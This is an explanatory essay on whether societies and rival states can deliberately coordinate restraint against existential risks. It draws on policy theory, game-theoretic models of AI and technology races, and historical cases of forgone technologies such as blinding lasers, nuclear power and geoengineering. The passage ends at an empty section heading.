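# Can collective deliberation coordinate responses to existential risk? The historical record of large decisions made by reasoning

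## What counts as a decision made by deliberation

Collective deliberation is a group's weighing of reasons for and against its options before it decides. Juries, parliaments and hiring committees do this. It is much less clear whether whole societies, or rival states acting together, have ever settled a major question this way. Historians and political scientists can usually point to another possible cause: a disaster that forced a decision, an interest the winners already had, or chance. The answer matters most for dangers that threaten every country at once, because a wrong decision about those may leave nobody able to correct it.

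### Risks that every state shares

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) distinguishes such risks from global disasters that humanity could survive and recover from. By its definition, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not qualify, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) lists three kinds of existential catastrophe besides extinction: a civilisation that collapses or stalls for good, one that reaches advanced technology in an irreparably bad form, and one that does well for a time and then permanently ruins its prospects. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only at the heat death of the universe, so extinction counts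 as a catastrophe only if it comes early.

Bostrom argued that most existential risk comes from human activity, especially future technology. Humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so one of them is unlikely to end the species in the next hundred. It has no such record with advanced biotechnology or machine intelligence. People who had examined the question by 2013 typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, a figure that rests heavily on subjective judgment. People could decide through deliberation not to build a dangerous technology, but they would have to do so before it caused a catastrophe. Societies learned to cope with poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by suffering many of them, but they might not survive a first existential catastrophe to learn from it. Bostrom observed that people have evolved no comparable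 mechanism, biological or cultural, for coping with existential risks.

A shared risk also tends to create a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off. A government that gives up a dangerous technology loses whatever advantage it would have brought, and still faces the danger if a rival builds it. Each government may therefore go ahead even though it knows the danger. Jared Diamond's *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* suggests that the most common failure may be that a society sees a problem but does not try to solve it, often because some people gain from behaviour that harms the rest. In his example, mining companies in Montana extracted the ore, declared bankruptcy and left the public with billions of dollars in clean-up costs. This case is simpler than a race between states because the companies came out ahead,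 whereas in a collective action problem they would have been harmed too.

Montana's legislature was able to pass a clean-up law in 1971, but no legislature has authority over sovereign states. Scholars of international relations describe the result as a security dilemma, in which a state arms because it cannot be sure of its neighbours, and the neighbours become alarmed and arm in turn. The sociologist Michael Mann, writing in New Left Review, accepts the mechanism but thinks its strength varies, since a dominant power such as nineteenth-century Britain can sometimes impose order on the others.

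### What deliberation is

In judging history, deliberation means comparing options by exchanging reasons before deciding, in a setting where the reasons can change the outcome. This is narrower than a common academic definition. In *Deliberative Democracy*, Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) require only mutual communication in which people weigh and reflect on their preferences, values and interests in a matter of common concern. They kept the definition minimal so that bad deliberation could still count as deliberation. The definition here also requires that reasons can change the outcome, because a government can hold a long and well-argued discussion about something it has already decided.

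*What is Collective Deliberation?*, by the philosopher Vasiliki Xiromeriti (2025), gives examples that help show what counts as collective deliberation. A group that wants to know when the train from Paris arrives has nothing to deliberate about, because it only needs a timetable. Friends chatting about French wines are not deliberating either, because they have no common question to resolve. People who each think over the same speech in private are deliberating individually. The members of a group can deliberate together without ending up with the same reasons. A company board, for example, may agree to raise wages because one member expects higher productivity, another is a socialist and another thinks it a moral duty. But members cannot force one another to take part, since the activity would then no longer be shared.

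The ban on force is hard to apply to states, which rarely talk without some threat in the background. Bächtiger and colleagues treat freedom from coercion as an ideal that no real discussion meets, and would judge institutions by how close they come to it. They also allow deliberation to end in a vote when disagreement remains. Bargaining is harder to classify because most real negotiations mix it with deliberation. In pure bargaining the parties arrive with fixed preferences and trade, while in deliberation they are "willing to revise preferences in light of discussion", according to a definition by the political theorist Simone Chambers that Politika quotes.

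### Four tests

A definition does not sort historical cases by itself. Four tests can do so roughly:

1. Timing: the decision came before serious harm.
2. Reasons: the record shows that the deciders compared options and that some of them changed their minds.
3. Cost: the deciders' prior interests do not already explain the choice.
4. Effect: the deciders carried the decision out, and it lasted.

These are working criteria, not an established scale, and each can mislead. Timing is ambiguous when a small disaster prompts people to avoid a large one. People sometimes change their minds in private and leave no record. The cost test will wrongly reject a case in which honest reasoning happened to match the deciders' interests. It also needs special care with existential risk, because everyone has an interest in staying alive. Only interests the deciders were already pursuing, such as territory,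 budgets or votes, count against a case. For effect, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats policy adoption as successful once a government has selected an idea over its competitors and formally adopted it. That standard is too loose here, because it would include a treaty that every signatory ignores.

A long debate does not by itself meet these criteria. The Roman Senate debated war and peace at length, as Mann notes in New Left Review. The senators argued about expected profit and ignored the loss of life, often with domestic rivalries in mind, and they usually approved the war. Such a debate might satisfy the reasons test, but it plainly fails the cost test.

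### Crisis, interest and accident

The timing test is meant to rule out crisis as the real cause of a decision, the cost test to rule out interest, and the reasons test to rule out accident. Each of these rival explanations has a serious theory behind it.

According to the crisis explanation, governments act on a known danger only after something has gone wrong. The theory comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 study of the US federal government described separate streams of problems competing for attention, policy ideas circulating among specialists, and politics, meaning the national mood, elections and the balance of power in Congress. Policy changes dramatically only when the three streams meet, in a brief "window of opportunity". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that solutions often have to exist before the window opens, because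 attention moves on faster than anyone can design one. Advocates therefore keep their proposals ready and wait for a suitable problem. A sudden disaster (a "focusing event") may open the window, but so may a change of government.

Kingdon's account gives deliberation a larger role than the crisis explanation that people draw from it. In the years before a window opens, researchers, officials and congressional staff circulate papers, hold hearings and revise one another's proposals until they look workable and affordable. Kingdon thought the content of these ideas was integral to the decision, not a smokescreen. On this reading, earlier argument determines much of what a government does when a crisis prompts it to act. But the framework fits almost anything, and it is easy to say afterwards that a window was open. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*,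 found 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, and they report a standing complaint that researchers do not define or measure its key concepts consistently.

The interest explanation attributes a decision to who had power and what they wanted. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, applied it to a question of survival. Analysts tend to explain a country's actions as though a single actor were pursuing a goal. Allison offered two alternatives. The actions may result from separate organisations following their routines, or from bargaining among several actors with different aims and unequal power. Allison called the bargaining account bureaucratic politics. Bargaining typically produces a compromise that nobody intended, and the outcome depends on "the power and skill of proponents and opponents" as well as their reasons.

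The missile crisis of October 1962 is a hard case for this view, because the ExCom, the small group that advised President Kennedy, looks like deliberation at its best. Its members compared an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade. Most of them favoured the air strike at first, but they settled on the blockade because they had a moral objection to a "Pearl Harbor in reverse" and believed that a limited, "surgical" strike would not reliably destroy the missiles. That belief was poorly founded. Air Force planners had classed the missiles as mobile and ruled out the limited strike without careful study. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days, and the limited strike became an option again. Allison also remarks that the memoirs of Kennedy's aides Sorensen and Schlesinger present the meetings as "rational deliberation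 among a unified group of equals" and play down the bargaining. Reasons, including the moral one, did count in 1962, but some of the facts came from an organisation with its own plans, and much of the account of the meetings came from participants. Anyone applying the reasons test therefore has to check both the facts the group relied on and the accounts of how it decided.

Decisions can come about by accident, without a crisis or a powerful interest behind them. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organized anarchies", organisations with unclear goals, a poor grasp of how their own methods work, and members who come and go. In such an organisation, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing arise more or less independently, and a decision results when they happen to come together. Kingdon later based the three streams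 on this idea.

Cohen and colleagues simulated the idea on a computer. Ten decision makers faced ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods, and they could make a choice only after putting in enough energy to deal with the problems attached to it. Across 324 combinations of structure, workload and order of arrival, an average of 12.3 problems remained unsolved, though only one choice remained unmade. Most of the completed choices solved no problems, because they were made before any problem had become attached or after the problems had moved elsewhere. This happened more often with important choices than with trivial ones, which fits the impression that important choices "often appear to just happen". Among choices that arrived early in hierarchical organisations, 86 per cent of the important ones and 54 per cent of the trivial ones were made without solving a problem.

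The simulation's results follow from its assumptions, which came largely from studies of universities. Cohen and colleagues expected the theory to describe part, but not all, of what almost any organisation does. Governments can also behave this way. In New Left Review, Mann blames the war of 1914 on a cascade of diplomatic misunderstandings and incoherent policy, despite all the rulers' calculations. Some courtiers had warned that the monarchies might fall, but they had lost the domestic power struggles, so interests as well as accident played a part in the war.

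### Racing and holding back

Governments that reason well may still fail because of how their choices interact. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes this problem precisely. Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to race for a dangerous technology or hold back. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

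In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting (here, racing) is best for each party whatever the others do, though all prefer joint cooperation to joint defection:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Joint racing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Joint restraint is not, because either state could go from 3 to 4 by racing.

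Now swap the 3s and the 4s, so that each state likes joint restraint better than racing alone. The result is a coordination game, in which cooperating is best for each party if it expects the others to cooperate:

| Coordination game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Joint restraint and joint racing are both Nash equilibria here, and only doubt about the other side keeps the two states from joint restraint, the better one. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A's expected payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing, so A does better by holding back when *p* exceeds one half. Talk can raise *p* above that threshold. If B promises restraint and A thinks the promise more likely true than false, A holds back, and B, expecting this, has no reason to break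 its word.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same sums give 1 + 2*p* for holding back and 2 + 2*p* for racing. Racing is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so a promise doesn't change A's better choice, even if A believes it completely.

Talk can fail in the coordination game too. A state that meant to race would still want its rival to hold back, since 3 is better than 2, so it would make the same promise as an honest state. But two governments can also argue about what the payoffs are. If both come to think that the technology would probably ruin a lone winner as well, the 4 for racing alone may drop below 3, and the dilemma becomes a coordination game. That would be deliberation in the full sense, because it changes what the parties want. Foresight alone is not enough. Bostrom wrote that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union "was predicted but occurred nevertheless".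 Inspections, penalties and repeated dealings can also alter the payoffs, as can a threshold of joint effort below which catastrophe strikes everyone.

There are four positions on what societies can do in such situations. The first is that competition determines the large decisions, and deliberation follows and mostly justifies or adjusts them. The second is that societies have deliberately given up technologies within their reach and can do so again. The third is that agreements between rivals last when they change the incentives so that each party prefers to keep its word. The fourth is that collective planning is the wrong thing to hope for, because trial and error, with many small corrections, copes better with dangers that nobody understands in advance.

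## The view that competition decides and deliberation follows

People who take the first position accept that governments argue about large questions, but think rivalry narrows the options so much that the arguing has little effect on the result. Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI makes this case in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* with the idea of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

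### How farming spread

Assadi's main historical example is agriculture. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger. When they fought foragers over land, they tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than foragers. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it. A band that thought foraging was the better life may well have been right, but it could still lose its land to a larger neighbouring group.

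Assadi offers this only as a plausible reading of the evidence, which includes genetic studies of how farmers spread across Europe. Modern life also seems to allow more choice. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions have probably slowed their economic growth. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

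Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may be temporary. People now live far above subsistence, but if economic growth eventually stops, population growth could use up the surplus. Technology also changes too quickly for competition to weed out the practices that do badly at any one stage. If technology stopped changing, competition could resume weeding them out. Both points concern a very distant future, and Assadi admits that they are speculative.

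### Three ways out, and the trouble with states

According to Assadi, any of three conditions could stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a government. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and policed the scheme themselves. The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which lets a group ignore its competitors. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not yet cross the ocean to reach them.

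If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least the product of the chances that each condition fails, given that the ones before it have failed. Someone who puts each of those chances at one half gets a minimum of one in eight, leaving extinction aside. Assadi endorses no particular figure, but uses the calculation to show how confident a person must be in at least one of the conditions to dismiss the danger. World government also brings its own danger, since a global tyranny would have no outside rivals to expose its failures.

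Realist scholars of international relations start from the absence of any authority above states, and they doubt that coordination between rivals can last. Assadi takes the reasoning from the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the larger share would make the first country stronger, and nothing would stop it from making new demands later, so the second may prefer to fight now. Both governments can reason well and still fail to agree, because neither can guarantee that it will keep to the agreement. Businesses solve this commitment problem with contracts that courts enforce, but no court can enforce agreements between states in the same way.

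States may also care more about their relative position than about safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry. If ψ is 1 and both advance equally, neither becomes more secure. A state that pauses alone loses security whenever its rival advances. Within a country, regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting safety to get ahead, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that this is much harder across borders.

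*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of shared ruin may not change a state's decision about whether to go first, because a catastrophe that strikes everyone cancels out when the state compares going first with letting its rival do so. The economist James Miller, quoted in *Elites and AI*, imagines a racehorse whose defeat would end the world. A gambler should bet everything on her, since he will either win or have no further use for the money. This reasoning assumes that the race will happen whatever the gambler does. If one state's restraint would lead the other to hold back, the catastrophe no longer cancels out.

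### A race to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how dangerous such a race would be. They designed their model for artificial intelligence, but it applies to any technology race with a large prize for finishing first. It works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
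3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
4. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams' safety levels then settle at a Nash equilibrium.

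In an example with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams start at full safety, and one considers cutting *s* by 0.1. The cut raises its chance of winning by about 0.1/µ, or 0.05, however many rivals it has. Since a win is worth about 1, the expected gain is about 0.05. The cut also adds 0.1 to the chance of disaster, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. With two teams the expected loss is 0.05, which cancels the gain, so both stay fully safe. With five teams the expected loss is only 0.02, so they all cut. Winning is worth less as safety falls, and the cutting stops at *s* = µ/(*en*) = 0.4, where the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

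Now suppose two teams can see each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 and 1.3. The leader sets its safety level at only 0.2, the gap between them. This gives it a score of 1.3, which the follower can match only by dropping every precaution and making disaster certain. If the leader were any more careful, the follower could overtake it and still have some chance of success. The chance of disaster is therefore 80 per cent, whereas the race would have been safe if both teams had known nothing. With a gap of 1 or more, the leader takes full precautions.

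Averaged over all possible capabilities, with µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

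Lower enmity reduces the danger in nearly every case. Adding teams generally increases it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more competitors also shifts resources towards speed.

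### What the model assumes

The finding about information depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a weaker state sometimes wins. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, unless small leads are close to decisive. Rivals who know each other's capabilities may cut corners if they are close, but they may also relax if they are far apart. Ignorance did not calm the race for the first atomic bomb. The American government did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

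The teams also choose only once, so nobody can respond to a rival that slows down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the firms risk a shared disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and racing without end no longer is. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down. It therefore races, although both firms would do better if they kept pace with safety research together.

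Hidden progress makes a pause less secure, because a firm that secretly breaks it can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race was safest when teams didn't know how advanced any of them were, but those teams had no agreement to hold back. Governments that want to hold back together need to see what the others are doing.

At *e* = 1 the 2013 model also treats defeat as no better than disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow a catastrophe to do more harm than victory does good, and model two states choosing between racing and pausing. Both pause out of self-interest if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. If they think it would be mild by comparison, both race, especially if they are evenly matched. At some levels of severity in between, they face a coordination game, and at others the leader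 pauses while the laggard races, hoping to overtake. The result depends on how bad the states believe a catastrophe would be, so argument could change it. But the model assumes that a pause removes the danger entirely and that racing carries a 15 per cent risk, and real governments would dispute both assumptions.

Competitors that fall behind make restraint harder to achieve. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) linked falling behind to unsafe choices in a laboratory race, though the analysis was exploratory and the risk fell only on the individual player. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

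### Whether leaders would use the chance

Even where restraint is possible, leaders have to recognise the danger and act on it. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether the world's elites would handle the creation of human-level AI "just fine". He answered "probably not", partly because of their record on climate change, the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis. His *Elites and AI* collects opinions on the question, which he did not present as representative.

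The pessimists in it include Miller, who thought the United States and China might race even if both understood the danger, and the cryptographer Wei Dai, who expected a last-minute scramble to slow down that would probably come too late. Anna Salamon, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, was more hopeful because nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone, whereas somebody would have profited if Germany had built the bomb first. Paul Christiano expected serious observers to see the problem coming years ahead and to have practised on slightly easier versions of it. Events have partly confirmed Christiano's view. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower development of frontier AI, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. This doesn't refute Miller's argument, which didn't depend on either country being unaware of the danger.

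Both sides cite the history of nuclear weapons. *How good is humanity at coordination?*, by Buck Shlegeris, describes two camps. One sees near misses and reckless systems, and concludes that people cannot be trusted with very dangerous technology. The other replies that what matters is the outcome, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Shlegeris leans towards the first camp but concedes that he would have lost a bet on that outcome. He would have won other bets, such as one on whether somebody would build a doomsday machine.

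The historical record is harder to interpret because people can look back only on disasters that left survivors. One commenter illustrated this by supposing that humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If competent, it has a 70 per cent chance of coming through unharmed, a 20 per cent chance that only one person in twenty survives and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If incompetent, it has a 10 per cent chance of coming through unharmed and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. Finding everyone alive then raises the probability of competence from 50 to 87.5 per cent, but only to 52 per cent if the calculation counts only what a survivor could expect to see. Another commenter thought this correction mattered less in practice, because a war that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of witnesses, and no such war has happened. The nuclear record is therefore some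 evidence of competence, though how much depends on a disputed point about probability. The record of arms races needs separate consideration, since a state can avoid war and still fail to stop building weapons.

### How far farming is a guide

The spread of farming differs from a decision by a few governments in almost every way that matters for deliberation. It took thousands of years and involved countless groups, most of which never met and none of which could have foreseen the result. Competition worked by replacing the groups that lost. Two or three governments considering a dangerous technology can talk, commission forecasts and watch one another, and a state that holds back for a few years does not usually disappear. Assadi accepts that choice and imitation seem to have shaped the modern world more than the older kind of selection did.

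The comparison fits better when a technology is cheap and many groups can develop it in secret, because a single defector may then force the rest to follow. It also fits slow changes that no single decision brings about. It fits existential catastrophe badly, because competition can spread a practice only if the groups that adopt it survive. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as something that happens if humanity does not go extinct first.

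The three conditions still leave a role for deliberation. The fishers of Alanya had to agree on their rules before the rules could protect them. In another of Assadi's examples, governments limited the chemicals damaging the ozone layer without a world government. Competition decided the spread of farming because the people involved had no way to decide jointly.

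## The view that societies have chosen restraint and can again

Some technologies have gone unused although people could build them and had reasons to want them. The historian Michael Bess (2022) argues in *Planet in Peril* that a technology can be feasible without being unavoidable, and gives the example of fast passenger planes. Orville Wright's first flight reached 6.8 miles per hour, and about forty years later a German jet fighter could exceed 540. Some science-fiction writers of the 1950s expected hypersonic planes to carry ordinary passengers between continents by 2000. Engineers did build supersonic airliners such as Concorde, but they cost too much to run and faced growing environmental objections. Airlines bought large, efficient planes instead, and today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

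Cost explains most of that story. People who think societies can deliberately give up a dangerous technology need clearer cases of restraint, meaning a choice not to develop, deploy or keep a technology that is within reach. Several of them have looked for such cases, mostly with artificial intelligence in mind, but their evidence comes largely from weapons, energy and medicine.

### Collecting the cases

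The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed the history in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Some of the technologies he covered merely arrived late. People had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Nobody had considered the shuttle and rejected it, so a delay like this shows only that useful inventions can take a long time to appear. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

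Projects that people planned and then dropped are closer to restraint. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. By Maas's count, states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, including Sweden's. The survey also includes civilian projects, such as OGAS, an early Soviet version of the internet that a government committee cancelled.

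AI Impacts, a research group, uses a stricter definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could expect to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work. They then pick a promising one and answer a set list of questions about it, including how much value the actor gave up and why. By October 2023 AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* had three investigated cases, with very rough estimates of what was at stake:

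| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened it |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the covid-19 pandemic | Ethics boards take the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

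Geoengineering here mainly means putting particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The first one for a covid vaccine took place only after several vaccines had been approved by the usual route. AI Impacts also lists cases that it has not investigated, including airships, nuclear explosions in construction, and dietary restrictions.

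In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who also writes for AI Impacts, gives a looser list of valuable technologies that people slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics. It includes fracking, gene drives, the recombinant DNA experiments that biologists paused in the 1970s, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace adds that even when nobody objects, the incentive to develop something can be weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

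None of these lists can show how often restraint happens, because their compilers searched for cases of it. Measuring how often it happens would take a list of tempting and dangerous technologies chosen without regard to whether societies held back from them. AI Impacts' definition is also too strict in one way for existential risks, which threaten the people who build a technology along with everyone else. It might exclude a government that gave up a weapon for fear of destroying itself.

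### Why people overlook restraint

Maas thinks restraint is more common than the documented cases suggest. People remember new weapons and failed arms control treaties, but the idea for a weapon that nobody built is barely recorded, if at all. When a state gives up a powerful technology because of its risks, later observers also tend to wrongly assume that the technology could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas compares this bias to how survival distorts the record of catastrophes.

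This is a good reason to expect more cases, but we can infer little from it about why they happened. When the record is lost, the reason could as easily have been a budget cut or a failed prototype as a reasoned refusal.

### Whether anyone wanted the technologies

Sceptics reply that societies give up only technologies that offer little advantage. Human cloning is a disputed example. Most countries banned it after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, and Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks the bans have held simply because very few people want it. Grace considers cloning and human genetic modification valuable because they could make a country more competitive, and notes that countries have barely pursued them even without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Both views could be right, since a technology might benefit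 a state in the long run and still have few customers today.

Blinding lasers look like a better case. A United Nations protocol adopted in 1995 and in force since 1998 bans laser weapons designed to blind people. Sandberg quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross as saying that this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that states had outlawed a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. States therefore acted early enough, but it is less clear how much they gave up. Interest in such weapons seems to be low, and developers have produced lasers that dazzle people, which may partly get round the ban. States probably gave up even less in the 1977 treaty against military weather modification, because cloud seeding, which the United States had tried in Vietnam, was limited and unreliable.

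AI Impacts concedes much of the objection in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which identifies uncertainty about who could have collected the benefits as the biggest reason to doubt its three cases. Getting a covid vaccine out two months earlier would have saved many lives, but it might not have earned Pfizer or Moderna any more money. If nobody could capture the gain, forgoing it took little restraint. Some of the benefits were easier to capture, however. Replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and governments spend money on public health because they want such gains.

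A technology may also be unattractive because of earlier restraint. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity reduced the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaply and safely. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but nobody can show this without experiments. An observer who sees only today's costs and doubts would underestimate what people gave up. This reply doesn't apply to cloning or blinding lasers, for which there was probably little demand even before any restraint.

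Grace's bolder answer is that the most dangerous technologies are also unattractive. A machine that would probably destroy its makers is worth nothing to them, so they have no incentive to build it. People around the world eat almost no sand, without a treaty, because they know it would do them no good. But a dangerous machine is unattractive only if its makers recognise the danger, and Grace accepts that they may not, or may care more about a chance of scientific success than about a distant disaster.

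### The technology completion conjecture

Even restraint that requires great sacrifice might only postpone a technology. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, formulated this idea as the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Banning a particular machine does not refute the conjecture, because people may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route achievable with very little effort.

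Sandberg illustrates the conjecture with Charles Babbage's mechanical programmable calculator, which Babbage envisioned in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991. Taken literally, the claim that people will build whatever they can build is false. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, while time and resources are finite, so even some fairly simple machines will never exist. Sandberg considers this objection uninteresting. He cares whether people could obtain any significant capability once somebody, possibly just one person or a small group, wanted it.

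Bostrom described two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve even with endless effort. Or people might be able to develop an important capability but never do so, even though research in general continued. Advocates of restraint would need a counterexample of the second kind, and no historical case can provide one, because the conjecture has no deadline and its defenders can always reply that a forgone technology will come later. The oldest date in AI Impacts' three case studies is 1964, when an American utility cancelled a nuclear power plant at Bodega Bay, California. Sixty years is a long time in politics, but it cannot show that a technology will never be developed.

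The conjecture leaves room for choice. As Bostrom pointed out, obtaining a capability does not mean using it. The conjecture also does not fix the order in which technologies arrive. The company Mechanize, however, wrote in a passage quoted by Cosmos Institute that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever choices people make now. Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that this ignores the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together, and he thinks the trend is in that direction.

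The order in which technologies arrive could matter a great deal. Sandberg suggests that if space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, people might have settled beyond Earth by the time a nuclear war became possible, and humanity would have been much less likely to die out in one. A pause of a few decades can therefore be worthwhile if people use it to develop protection. The late arrivals in Maas's survey show that long delays are possible, since it can take a very long time for anyone to take up a useful invention.

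How long a pause can last depends partly on the technology. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single body can decide on a ban and enforce it. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and in secret. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s partly because code is easy to copy. Nuclear weapons have been easier to control because they happen to need rare materials and costly plants. If household ingredients had been enough, a ban would have had little chance of working. None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective, and he expects that somebody will eventually develop a cheap and deadly technology even if it is illegal.

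Incomplete restraint is tolerable when danger grows with the amount of a technology in use. To someone worried about nuclear waste, two power stations are probably about twice as bad as one, so halving the number halves the problem. But AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

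### Reasons, opposition and cost

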